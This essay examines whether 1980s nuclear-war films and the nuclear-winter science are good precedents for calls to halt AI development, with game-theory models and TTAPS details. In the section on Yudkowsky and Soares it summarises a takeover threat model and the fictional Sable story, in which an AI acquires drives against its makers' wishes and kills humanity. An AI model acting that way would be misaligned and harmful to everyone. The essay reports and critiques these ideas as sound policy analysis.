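# Cold War stories of nuclear catastrophe as precedents for calls to halt AI development

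## The comparison and the background it needs

Campaigners who want to stop or restrain the development of advanced AI often cite a precedent from the last decade of the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991. In the early 1980s, scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and cool the planet, and film-makers depicted such a war. In 1987, the two governments signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. The campaigners believe the warnings helped bring about the treaty, and they hope storytellers can have a similar influence on AI.

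Aza Raskin put this hope briefly in March 2026, when he told Tristan Harris that "we need a Day After for AI". The two men co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for its criticism of social media, and were speaking on its podcast, in *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*. *The Day After* is an American television film about a nuclear war and its aftermath, and more than a hundred million people watched its broadcast in November 1983. As the two men told it, President Ronald Reagan saw the film, wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed, came to think of nuclear war as something everyone would lose, and four years later signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to cut arsenals. Harris allowed that the film "wasn't the magic bullet that solved everything", but called it an example of how a film can nudge the world. He suggested that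 *The AI Doc*, a documentary featuring both men that opened in American cinemas that week, could do the same.

Harris explained why he thinks a film is the right tool in an interview with the writer Sam Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He said a society can change course either by waiting for "a Chernobyl", a disaster that forces a clampdown, or by seeing the danger and acting first. People who work on AI risk also speak of a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real. In 1983, he said, everybody already knew what an atomic bomb looked like, but people avoided thinking about where escalation would end, and the film made them face it together. On the podcast with Raskin, he stressed the importance of facing it together. People who worry alone do not know that others worry too, so a film that everyone has seen can create common knowledge,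 in which each viewer knows about the danger and knows that the others know.

### The Future of Life awards

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, has created two prizes based on this Cold War history. One, the Future of Life Award, goes to people who helped make the present much better than it might have been and who got little recognition at the time. Each winner receives $50,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

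In 2022 the Future of Life Institute honoured eight people for discovering and publicising nuclear winter, the prolonged cooling that follows when smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight. They included three of the five scientists who wrote the 1983 study known as TTAPS, after the initials of Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. The institute's citation, *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022), claims that both Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev credited the discovery with helping to end the nuclear arms race.

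A year later the prize went to the makers of two films, *The Day After* and *WarGames*, a thriller about a teenager and a military computer whose best-known line is "the only winning move is not to play". The Future of Life Institute makes bolder claims in *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023). It says that *WarGames* prompted Reagan to look into the weaknesses of American defence computers and to issue the first presidential directive on computer security, and that *The Day After* changed his mind about nuclear policy, "leading him to sign" the treaty of 1987. The institute titled its accompanying video "How two films saved the world from nuclear war". The two citations credit much the same outcome to different causes, a body of science and a television film, and both could be right if neither was decisive.

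The institute does not state a lesson for AI policy in either citation, but it does campaign on AI, and what it asks for varies. In October 2025 it launched a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for their doing so. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the statement that day. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to the following March, quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand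 for adequate safety measures. It also includes a poll in which 64% of Americans held that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% backed the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by counting everyone outside the 5%, which is a much looser claim than the poll supports.

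The institute chose a milder message for its advertising. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced advertisements about jobs, children and human dignity, starting in five states, with a budget of up to $8 million. They call for safety rules and do not mention a halt. A month later, a coalition revived the stronger demand in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, with a clause that would prohibit superintelligence on much the same scientific condition.

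### A book that asks for a halt

Halt-premised AI narratives are stories in which advanced AI ends in catastrophe unless people stop its development, because the means of making it safe will not arrive in time. The plainest example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which Little, Brown published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for over twenty years, and Soares is its president. Their thesis is that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say that they are not exaggerating for effect.

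AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) lays out the reasoning chapter by chapter. Engineers build a modern AI model by starting from billions of random numbers, which an automated process adjusts repeatedly until the outputs improve, rather than by writing it line by line. Developers can therefore select for behaviour but cannot directly install a motive. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Ancestors who sought out energy-rich food survived, but their descendants turned out to love sweetness itself, and invented sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. Similarly, an AI that behaves well in training may end up with drives that conflict with its makers' wishes once it has more power over its surroundings. Yudkowsky and Soares consider alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, far beyond present methods. They argue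 that a misaligned system would need resources for its own ends and would outthink anyone who stood in the way. They do not claim to know how it would win, but they regard human extinction as an "easy call", in the way that anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict its moves.

The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't specify how the catastrophe would happen, so the middle part of the book gives a fictional example. A company named Galvanic builds an AI named Sable and sets it to work on a large suite of mathematics problems. The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, recounts that Sable eventually kills off humanity with a laboratory-made cancer, and that AI researchers are among its first targets. According to India's World's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book offers the story as one illustration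 among many possible disasters, not as a prediction. The story has since been adapted into a 40-minute video. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video cuts several plot points and brings Sable's abilities closer to those of existing systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global halt under an international treaty, with inspectors monitoring clusters of AI chips much as they monitor nuclear facilities today. They draw the nuclear parallel in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website. They write that North Korea defied international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders understand that "there are no winners in a nuclear holocaust". They think a government that understood superintelligence would hold back for the same reason. In their view, people who expect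 some country to cheat are picturing a gamble with a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, which a reckless leader might well take. They think the real odds are far worse and call AI development "a race to suicide". If a government remains unconvinced, they want the treaty's members to threaten force, and to use it if necessary.

This plan depends on people hearing the warning. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, argues that society will not stop a suicide race it does not know about, and that campaigners have achieved little by talking about deepfakes or job losses instead. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten describes this as a bet on how the public will respond. Other safety advocates expect a moderate tone to preserve their access to government and industry, while MIRI expects people tired of cautious messaging to respond to a blunt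 case.

Many reviewers doubted that the case was sound. The most useful objection, made in a Lawfare review, is that the thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A reader who is unsure about any of them can find the Sable story gripping and still not see a need to halt AI development.

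### *The AI Doc* and the "default path"

*The AI Doc* is a documentary in which co-director Daniel Roher, who is expecting his first child, asks people in the field whether this is a good time to have one. He first interviews people who fear the worst, including extinction. After his wife tells him to find hope, he interviews optimists and then the heads of three of the five leading AI companies, who do not reassure him. The team filmed more than forty people, and Ted Tremper, a producer, asked nearly all of them how a documentary about AI could go wrong. Some said it would go wrong if he made a killer-robot film, and others said it would if he fell for industry hype.

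Another producer, Daniel Kwan, told the Center for Humane Technology that the makers of *The Day After* had an easier task in one respect. Nuclear war has "one basic worst case scenario", and once a film shows it, everyone can agree that they do not want it. AI affects so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies", so the team settled on Roher's own story. Kwan hopes viewers leave certain of only one thing, that "the default path we're on is not the one we want".

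That is less than a halt, and people with quite different plans can use the phrase. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, which is itself building advanced models, urged the whole industry to depart from the "default path". Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari replied by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Team Human, a campaign that more than sixty online video creators launched in October 2026, falls between those positions. It seeks an international agreement to slow AI down, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

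*The AI Doc* has so far had a much smaller audience than *The Day After*. It earned about $1.3 million at the box office, which at ordinary ticket prices means roughly a hundred thousand people.

### The Cold War in brief

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. By 1980 each superpower had spread its long-range warheads across missile silos, submarines and bombers, so that no surprise attack could destroy them all, and those left could have wrecked the attacker's cities. A government that understood this had a strong reason not to strike first. But either side might mistake a false alarm for a real attack, or its planners might persuade themselves that they could fight and win a limited nuclear war.

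In the early 1980s the United States had roughly 23,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union, by outside estimates, had more than 30,000. Medium-range missiles in Europe caused particular alarm because they left little time to think. Soviet SS-20s could reach any West European capital, and the American Pershing II, fired from West Germany, could hit Soviet territory in about ten minutes.

Relations were at their worst in 1983. In March Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced a research programme on missile defence, which Soviet leaders took for an attempt to escape retaliation. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September Soviet early-warning equipment signalled American missile launches that had not happened, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov,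 judged the alarm false. In November NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. Some Soviet forces went on higher alert, though historians still dispute how seriously Moscow feared a real attack.

The main dates on either side of that year are these:

- June 1979: Presidents Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev sign SALT II, a treaty that caps long-range missiles and bombers. The US Senate never ratifies it.
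- December 1979: NATO governments decide to station 572 American medium-range missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless talks make them unnecessary. Soviet troops invade Afghanistan two weeks later.
- 1980: Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, drafts the call for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Reagan wins the presidency in November.
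- November 1981: American and Soviet negotiators open talks on medium-range missiles in Geneva.
- June 1982: Up to a million people gather in New York in support of disarmament and a freeze.
- November 1983: ABC broadcasts *The Day After*. Within days the first Pershing IIs arrive in West Germany and the Soviet delegation walks out of the Geneva talks.
- December 1983: The journal *Science* publishes TTAPS.
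- March 1985: Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader. In November he and Reagan meet in Geneva and declare that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".
- October 1986: Reagan and Gorbachev discuss deep cuts in Reykjavik and part without a deal.
- December 1987: They sign the INF Treaty, which eliminates ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

### The argument

The campaigners mostly tell this history as an anecdote and leave the reasoning implicit. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion.

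1. The nuclear stories of the 1980s, scientific and fictional, convinced people that nuclear war was unwinnable, meaning that it would leave every side worse off than if it had not taken place, whoever came out ahead.
2. That conviction helped to produce arms control, above all the INF Treaty.
3. Stories about AI can convince people in the same way that a race to superintelligence is unwinnable.
4. Conviction about AI would lead to a halt, as conviction about nuclear war led to treaties.

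Conclusion: halt-premised AI narratives are a sound route to a halt.

Hardly anyone asserts the whole argument at once. On premise 2, the Future of Life Institute claims more than the argument needs, saying that a film led a president to a treaty, while Harris claims only a slight influence. Raskin and Harris plainly hope that premise 3 is true, but they want the conviction to lead to a departure from the default path, which may or may not mean a halt.

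Premise 4 is closest to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect leaders who foresee their own deaths to keep a treaty and help enforce it. As evidence, they cite eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war and enforcement against proliferation up to the American strike on Iran in June 2025, rather than the account of Reagan and the television film. Someone who rejected that account entirely could still accept their case for a treaty, but would lose a reason to think that stories are the way to get one.

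## What it means to say that nobody can win

The first premise of the argument is that nuclear stories convinced people that nuclear war was unwinnable. Someone convinced of this could make any of three demands. The mildest is that nobody use nuclear weapons. A stronger one is that nobody own them, which would require governments to dismantle their arsenals. The third is that nobody build them in the first place. A call to halt AI development is a demand about building, so it matters which of the three the nuclear stories supported.

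### Using, owning and building

Cold War stories of nuclear catastrophe mostly supported the demand that nuclear weapons not be used. In *WarGames*, a military computer sets out to win a nuclear war, and its designer, Stephen Falken, says he could never teach it futility, the idea "that there's a time when you should just give up". Kurt Cobb, who applies the film to AI in Resilience's *Could AI lead to the destruction of civilization?* (2026), takes Falken to mean that there is no way to win a nuclear war. The computer eventually works this out and calls off its attack, and the film ends with the missiles still in their silos.

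The claim that nobody can win a nuclear war supports disarmament only with a further premise, such as the belief that weapons kept for long enough will eventually go off through accident or misjudgement. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size, low enough that no war could set off a climatic catastrophe. This would have limited the weapons each side could own, but left both with some. Campaigners for the nuclear freeze wanted to stop production and leave existing weapons in place. Others, including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, raised the idea of a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The historian Theodore Draper, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1982, noted that "no-first-use" and "the freeze" had become popular slogans together but were not similar.

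The closest nuclear parallel to calls to halt AI development dates from October 1949, when a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against developing the hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, added a note calling the weapon's "very existence and the knowledge of its construction a danger to humanity", a line Sagan quotes at the head of his article. President Harry Truman went ahead anyway, and American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The government thus built the weapon despite a warning from its own experts. Because their advice was secret, though, its failure is weak evidence about what a public story might have done.

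People who believe in deterrence accept the demand that nuclear weapons never be used but reject the demand that nobody own them. In August 1982 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, sent a letter to seventy publications, and The New York Review of Books printed it. "We do not believe there could be any 'winners' in a nuclear war", he wrote, and he said the whole American strategy therefore aimed to deter one. He thought deterrence required weapons and a believable readiness to fire them. In an exchange of letters with Draper, he insisted that "if our forces cannot be used effectively, if necessary, neither can they credibly deter" (Weinberger and Draper, 1983). The strategist Bernard Brodie had laid the foundation for this view in 1946. In a passage that Risso (2022) quotes in *Deterrence & Reassurance*, he wrote that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars and from now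 on must be to avert them.

Weinberger agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war while he was in charge of buying the missiles. A viewer could likewise accept everything that *The Day After* implies about using nuclear weapons and still not object to building something dangerous. A warhead in storage destroys nothing, so a country can hold it as a threat without using it. It is hard to see an equivalent compromise for superintelligence, at least as the halt advocates describe it. Soares thinks that if AI companies get to superintelligence "everyone dies", whatever its owners meant to do with it, so on his view nobody could keep one in reserve.

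### The winnable-war debate

Around 1980 some American strategists rejected the claim that nobody could win a nuclear war. Part of the disagreement was over what "win" meant. Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* quotes a 1956 article by Paul Nitze, later one of Reagan's arms negotiators, who used "win" to compare the two sides' positions after the war. Nitze thought one side might well win decisively in this sense and be able to give the loser orders. Such a war could still be unwinnable in the sense the AI campaigners need, because the victor could end up far worse off than if there had been no war.

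The strategists had a serious reason to think about victory. If the only American plan was all-out retaliation, carrying it out would have been suicidal, and Soviet leaders might not have believed the threat. Colin Gray warned in *Nuclear Strategy* that if deterrence failed, a president would have to surrender or go on without a clear strategy. Limited strikes seemed to offer an alternative. According to Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*, James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in the mid-1970s, argued that attacks on military installations were less likely to escalate than attacks on cities, and that threatening them would be more believable to an enemy. In 1980 President Carter adopted a directive, PD-59, that shifted the main targets of American retaliation from Soviet population centres to Soviet leaders and forces. Risso writes that the directive encouraged the idea that one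 side could win a limited nuclear war without mutual annihilation.

*Victory Is Possible* (1980), by Colin Gray and Keith Payne in *Foreign Policy*, is the best-known statement of the idea that a nuclear war could be won. They opened by saying that nuclear war, unlike Armageddon, "can have a wide range of possible outcomes". They argued that officials who thought nobody could survive a nuclear war were planning so badly that they might make this true. They wanted the United States to plan to defeat the Soviet Union while limiting its own losses enough to recover. This meant striking Soviet weapons quickly, to reduce the number that could be fired back, and defending the American homeland against the rest.

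Accounts differ widely on what losses the two men considered acceptable. Arms Control Wonk gives a limit of 100 million American dead. Lewis (2004), in *Its only 20 million killed …*, quotes them as expecting good strategy and homeland defences to reduce American casualties to about 20 million. The first figure probably describes the most a country could bear, and the second what they hoped to achieve. Lewis found the same 20 million in the work of the strategist Herman Kahn, who wrote in 1961 that preparation might keep casualties to 2 to 20 million instead of 50 to 100 million. Kahn thought the difference would decide whether Soviet leaders felt free to do as they liked.

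Civil defence was essential to these hopes. Planners proposed "crisis relocation", a mass evacuation of cities before an expected attack, which the Cato Institute describes as a companion to the strategy of limited war. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported estimates that a major American attack would kill between 50 million and 100 million Soviet citizens if they stayed where they were. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official under Weinberger, thought that Americans could shelter in holes covered with doors and three feet of earth. "If there are enough shovels to go around", he told a reporter, "everybody's going to make it". He expected the country to recover in two to four years. *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008), published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts the episode and says that few of his colleagues agreed with him.

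The Pentagon's official plans were more cautious but went in the same direction. In March 1982 Weinberger signed five-year guidance that directed American forces to prepare for a prolonged nuclear war, to "prevail" in it, and to keep enough weapons in reserve that the United States would never be disarmed while an enemy was still armed. The guidance leaked in May, a month after Reagan had begun to say publicly that a nuclear war could not be won. Weinberger denied any contradiction and said that a defence secretary who planned not to prevail ought to be impeached. His position is coherent if "prevail" has Nitze's meaning of ending the war as the stronger side, since a government can prefer that outcome and still expect the war to be a disaster for everyone.

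Critics doubted above all that anyone could keep such a war limited. Sagan argued that communications would fail, people would panic, and leaders would have almost no time for decisions affecting millions of lives. He added that many military targets are in or near cities, so a strike on weapons and factories would burn cities too. General David Jones, the country's most senior military officer until 1982, told the Washington Post that he did not "see much of a chance of nuclear war being limited or protracted", and he called preparing for a long one a potential "bottomless pit". Harold Brown, who was defence secretary when Carter issued PD-59, wrote after leaving office that a nuclear war could kill over 100 million Americans in its first half-hour, with as many dead again in the Soviet Union and in Europe. Spurgeon Keeny and Wolfgang Panofsky argued in *Nuclear Weapons in the 1980s* that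 the two populations would remain each other's hostages whatever the doctrine, because defences could not stop enough warheads. The nuclear-winter studies later added self-deterrence, the possibility that an attack would ruin the attacker through its effect on the climate.

Draper called the prospect of a controlled nuclear war a "perverse and dangerous" temptation, because people who think some nuclear wars are tolerable are more likely to start one. According to Risso, the British historian Michael Howard complained that Western experts treated their own civil defence as common sense but Soviet civil defence as preparation for an attack.

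The critics had the stronger argument on escalation, though nobody has tested it. They also persuaded much of the public. Time (1982) observed that official statements about winnable war had almost exactly the opposite of their intended effect and brought new voters to the nuclear freeze campaign. This was a year before *The Day After*, so the public's alarm came partly from officials explaining their plans, not only from films.

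The strategists may have misjudged Soviet thinking about nuclear war. The historian Richard Pipes argued in Commentary's *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight & Win a Nuclear War* that Moscow believed it could win, but former Soviet officials later told interviewers otherwise. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, a Soviet Defence Ministry study of 1968 found that Moscow could not win even by striking first, and in 1981 the General Staff concluded that any nuclear use would be catastrophic. These are recollections, and the officials had reasons to make their old government sound sensible. If they are right, the Soviet leadership knew throughout the 1970s that it could not win a nuclear war and expanded its arsenal anyway.

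### A race between two builders

Suppose two sides each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to build superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets 3. If one builds alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both build, each gets 2. The numbers represent how much each side likes an outcome. If anyone builds, a catastrophe follows with probability *p*, and both sides get −100 instead. One side's average result is then as follows:

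| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 1 − 101*p* |
| Build | 4 − 104*p* | 2 − 102*p* |

Against a rival who stops, building yields 4 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, for an average of 4 − 104*p*. Stopping yields a certain 3, so it is better once *p* exceeds 1/104, or about 1%. Against a rival who builds, catastrophe is equally likely whether this side builds or stops, and building beats stopping by 1 − *p*, which is above zero for every *p* below 1. A side that is sure its rival will build therefore does better by building too, even if it puts the risk at 90%.

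When *p* is below 1/104, each side is better off building, whatever the other does, even though both would be happier if both stopped. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to S. M. Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), the economist Thomas Schelling used it to model the nuclear standoff when he defended mutual assured destruction. Above 1/104 the race becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint only if the other is restrained. Fear of catastrophe then makes a stable halt possible, but it does not get two sides out of a race they are already in, because neither wants to be the only one to stop.

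Both sides also have to share the fear. If one side believes that *p* is 10% and the other believes it is 0.1%, the confident side expects 3.9 from building if its rival stops and 1.9 if its rival builds. Stopping would bring it 3 and 0.9 respectively, so it builds in either case. The worried side can work this out, and its best reply is to build as well, because it then expects −8.2 from building and −9.1 from stopping. It joins a race that it considers terrible, although it would have preferred the 3 it would get if both sides stopped.

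All this depends on *p* being the same whether one side builds or both do. If each project instead carries an independent risk of *p*, two projects are nearly twice as dangerous as one. Once *p* exceeds 1/102, stopping is then better even against a rival that builds, and fear alone can end the race. When a single builder brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, a second side does better to stay out if joining would add more than about 0.9 percentage points to that risk. Racing might well add that much, since companies in a hurry cut corners. But when a dozen companies are already building, any one of them can tell itself that leaving would change nothing.

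The example also assumes two players who have the same preferences and decide only once, whereas real companies and governments can watch each other and respond. If they could verify compliance, they could also sign a treaty that punishes whoever builds. The value of −100 is arbitrary, and a worse catastrophe would lower the 1% threshold while a milder one would raise it.

### Harris's two fears

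In October 2026 Tristan Harris told Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that the race will change once people fear "all of us losing" more than "me losing to you". Whether this holds in the example depends on what each side expects of the other. If a side is certain its rival will build, it should build too, however much it fears a common disaster, because stopping would not prevent one. If it is certain its rival will stop, it has no reason to fear losing and only has to resist the temptation to get ahead.

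But real decision-makers are usually unsure, and for them Harris is close to right. Suppose a side thinks its rival is equally likely to build or to stop. If it stops and the rival builds, it gives up 1 − *p* by losing to the rival. If it builds and the rival would have stopped, it gives up 104*p* − 1, mostly by putting everyone in danger. It should stop when the second amount is larger, which happens once *p* passes about 1.9%. The more a side fears catastrophe, the less it has to trust its rival before halting. At a *p* of 2%, it should stop only if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to stop. At a *p* of 10%, a 9% chance is enough.

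Fear of losing has the opposite effect. In an interview that Hampton reposted in *The most important summary of Tech Lord motivation for A.I*, Harris said that AI executives dread losing to someone they consider worse than themselves. If being left behind is worth −50 to a side instead of 1, then at the same 10% risk that side needs to be 83% confident that its rival will stop. Harris's two fears do work against each other, as he says, but they do so by changing how much trust each side needs. A film that frightens people without changing what they expect of their rivals may not be enough.

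Harris's interest in common knowledge therefore makes more sense than the idea that a film simply frightens people into stopping. While the Soviet studies were secret, Pipes could tell American readers that Moscow expected to win. Both governments might have found restraint easier if each had known what the other privately believed. With AI, the knowledge has to reach the people who decide whether to build it. People in a cinema can learn that their neighbours are frightened and still not know what a rival laboratory will do.

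### Builders who expect to win safely

Many builders do not think they are in a suicide race. They expect their own system to be safe, or at least safer than a competitor's, so building can look like a precaution. Suppose that a careless rival working alone would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a careful company could cut this to 10% by joining the race and getting there first. By its own figures, the company should expect −8.2 from building and −19.2 from stopping, so a greater fear of disaster will make it more eager to build.

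People with no product to sell also commonly doubt the size of the risk. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book and supported precautions, but said he was sceptical that the current course would lead to human extinction. Soares lists his comment among the book's endorsements.

Halt advocates reply first by citing AI developers' own estimates of the risk. Resilience reports Soares as saying that people developing AI put the chance of it destroying civilisation at 10 to 25%, and asking who would board a plane with those odds of crashing. The estimate comes second-hand from a critic, and developers' views vary. Still, even 10% is far above the threshold in the example, so anyone who accepts that figure ought to want a general halt. The plane comparison is less helpful for achieving one, because a passenger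 can refuse to board, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that a rival causes. Cobb similarly observes that no AI company wants to restrict itself before the others do.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that the careful company would be no safer than its rivals, because care does not make up for not knowing how to align a superintelligence. In the example, this means that *p* is close to 1 no matter who builds it. If they are right, winning is worth almost nothing, so the company has no reason to join the race and gives up almost nothing by stopping, even if its rivals carry on. Whether they are right is a technical question about alignment, and a builder who disagrees with them on it can accept all of the game theory and keep going.

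## Nuclear winter as scientific backing for the story

Game theory can be used to work out how two rivals should respond to a possible catastrophe, but not how bad the catastrophe would be or how it would happen. In 1983, five scientists who had studied volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and Martian dust storms proposed answers to both questions for nuclear war. Their study, TTAPS, added a scientific calculation to the stories of nuclear catastrophe that film-makers were telling that year.

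### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city sets fire to buildings, fuel tanks, plastics and asphalt roofs. These fires give off soot, a black smoke that strongly absorbs sunlight. Their heat carries the smoke up several kilometres, and a firestorm, in which many fires merge into one, can carry some of it to the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather. Sunlight then warms the sooty air and makes it rise further. *Nuclear winter* (1985), a review for Physics Today by the physicists Levi and Rothman, described a simulation that started with 170 million tonnes of smoke between 2 and 5 kilometres up. Part of it rose to between 15 and 25 kilometres, where there is no rain to wash it out. After three weeks of July sunshine, about ten times as much smoke remained as in a run where sunlight did not heat the smoke.

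Soot cools the ground because it blocks incoming sunlight but lets most of the ground's heat escape as infrared radiation, the reverse of what a greenhouse gas does. The amount of cooling depends heavily on the smoke's height, which is why scientists still argue about how high it would rise. In a deliberately crude calculation, not a forecast, Levi and Rothman got an average surface temperature of 30°C without smoke, 9°C with smoke below the greenhouse gases, and −39°C with smoke above them.

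Crops fail well before temperatures get that low. After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, the average temperature fell by only about 1°C, yet snow fell in New England the following June. In his *Foreign Affairs* article on the policy lessons of TTAPS, Sagan wrote that a fall of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn. Cities hold about a week's food, and many countries that no bomb would hit depend on imported grain. He also explained that hundreds of megatons of nuclear tests had not cooled the planet because governments had spread them over many years and held them above deserts, atolls and tundra, where they started no fires.

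### The TTAPS calculation

Paul Crutzen and John Birks had the central idea in 1982, when they estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a nuclear war burned a million square kilometres of forest. The TTAPS group added smoke from burning cities and calculated temperatures. They used a one-dimensional model of light and heat moving up and down a single column of air, without winds or oceans. They assumed that smoke and dust would immediately spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere.

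The baseline war in the nuclear winter study used 5,000 megatons, over a third of the superpowers' combined arsenals, in 10,400 explosions. A fifth of the explosive power fell on cities and industry and the rest on military targets. The fires burned 240,000 square kilometres of city and 500,000 of forest and produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke. Land in the model cooled by about 30°C in the first 20 days and had not fully recovered after a year. The study's paper, *Nuclear winter* (1983), reported that many wars of several thousand megatons could each lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C and cut daylight to a few per cent of normal.

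Those temperatures are for a planet without oceans. The group estimated that the oceans' warmth would reduce the cooling by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts.

They estimated the smoke by multiplying four numbers. The outer parts of cities accounted for more than half of the estimate, and the table compares their inputs for those areas with the range Levi and Rothman thought reasonable two years later.

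| Input for outer cities | TTAPS | Levi and Rothman's range |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned (square kilometres) | 228,000 | 57,000 to 228,000 |
| Fuel burned per square metre | 15 kg | 10 to 40 kg |
| Share of fuel that becomes fine smoke | 4.5% | 1 to 4% |
| Share of smoke that rain does not remove at once | 75% | 50 to 100% |

With the TTAPS values, 3.4 billion tonnes of fuel burn and produce 154 million tonnes of smoke, of which 115 million stay in the air. Levi and Rothman considered the burned area very improbable, because it would require spreading the bombs over nearly every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world. Real planners would aim many warheads at the same place, perhaps sixty at Moscow alone. Allowing for uncertainty in every input, they concluded that a war on this scale might produce between 4 million and 318 million tonnes of smoke. At the bottom of that range,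 the surface might even warm slightly.

Smoke also has a nonlinear effect on light. A smoke layer with an absorption optical depth of *τ* lets through a fraction *e*^−*τ* of the light from an overhead sun. The TTAPS baseline has a *τ* of about 1.6, so the smoke absorbs about 80% of that light. Half as much smoke would still absorb about 55%. The sky could therefore still be dark even if an estimate of the smoke were badly wrong, unless the true amount were very small.

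### The 100-megaton case and Sagan's threshold

One TTAPS scenario used only 100 megatons, a fiftieth of the baseline, in a thousand fairly small warheads that burned city centres. Land temperatures stayed below freezing for months. Sagan, who described the scenario as an attack on the centres of 100 major cities in NATO and the Warsaw Pact, thought this was perhaps the study's most striking result. From this and the other scenarios, he inferred a rough threshold for climatic catastrophe of 500 to 2,000 warheads. He added that a prudent government would assume a threshold below that range. The superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so he called for a cut of more than 90%.

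The 100-megaton case used assumptions that produce much more smoke than the baseline's. Levi and Rothman found that the group had doubled both the density of fuel and the share of each city that counts as its centre, and had more than doubled the share of fuel that ends up as lasting smoke. With the baseline's inputs, the same attack would have produced roughly a tenth as much smoke. They also estimated that the burned area equalled a tenth of the built-up land of about 1,000 cities, which had more than 500 million inhabitants in total. That was ten times the number of cities Sagan gave. A hundred megatons might be enough to cause a nuclear winter, but only in a war designed to burn as many city centres as possible, so the case is a poor basis for a general limit on warheads.

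### Ruin without retaliation

The threshold mattered to strategists because any serious first strike seemed likely to cross it. Sagan counted about 1,050 American and 1,400 Soviet missile silos, added airfields, ports and command posts, and allowed two or three warheads for each target. He estimated that a convincing strike on either country would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. Even an attacker who faced no retaliation would win "a pyrrhic victory of ten days' duration", after which the wind would carry the smoke to the attacker's own territory.

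Self-deterrence, unlike ordinary deterrence, doesn't require an opponent who survives the attack and is willing to retaliate. In February 1984, a writer in The Harvard Crimson concluded that the TTAPS findings made survivable weapons and retaliation unnecessary, because a country that struck first would destroy itself whatever its victim did.

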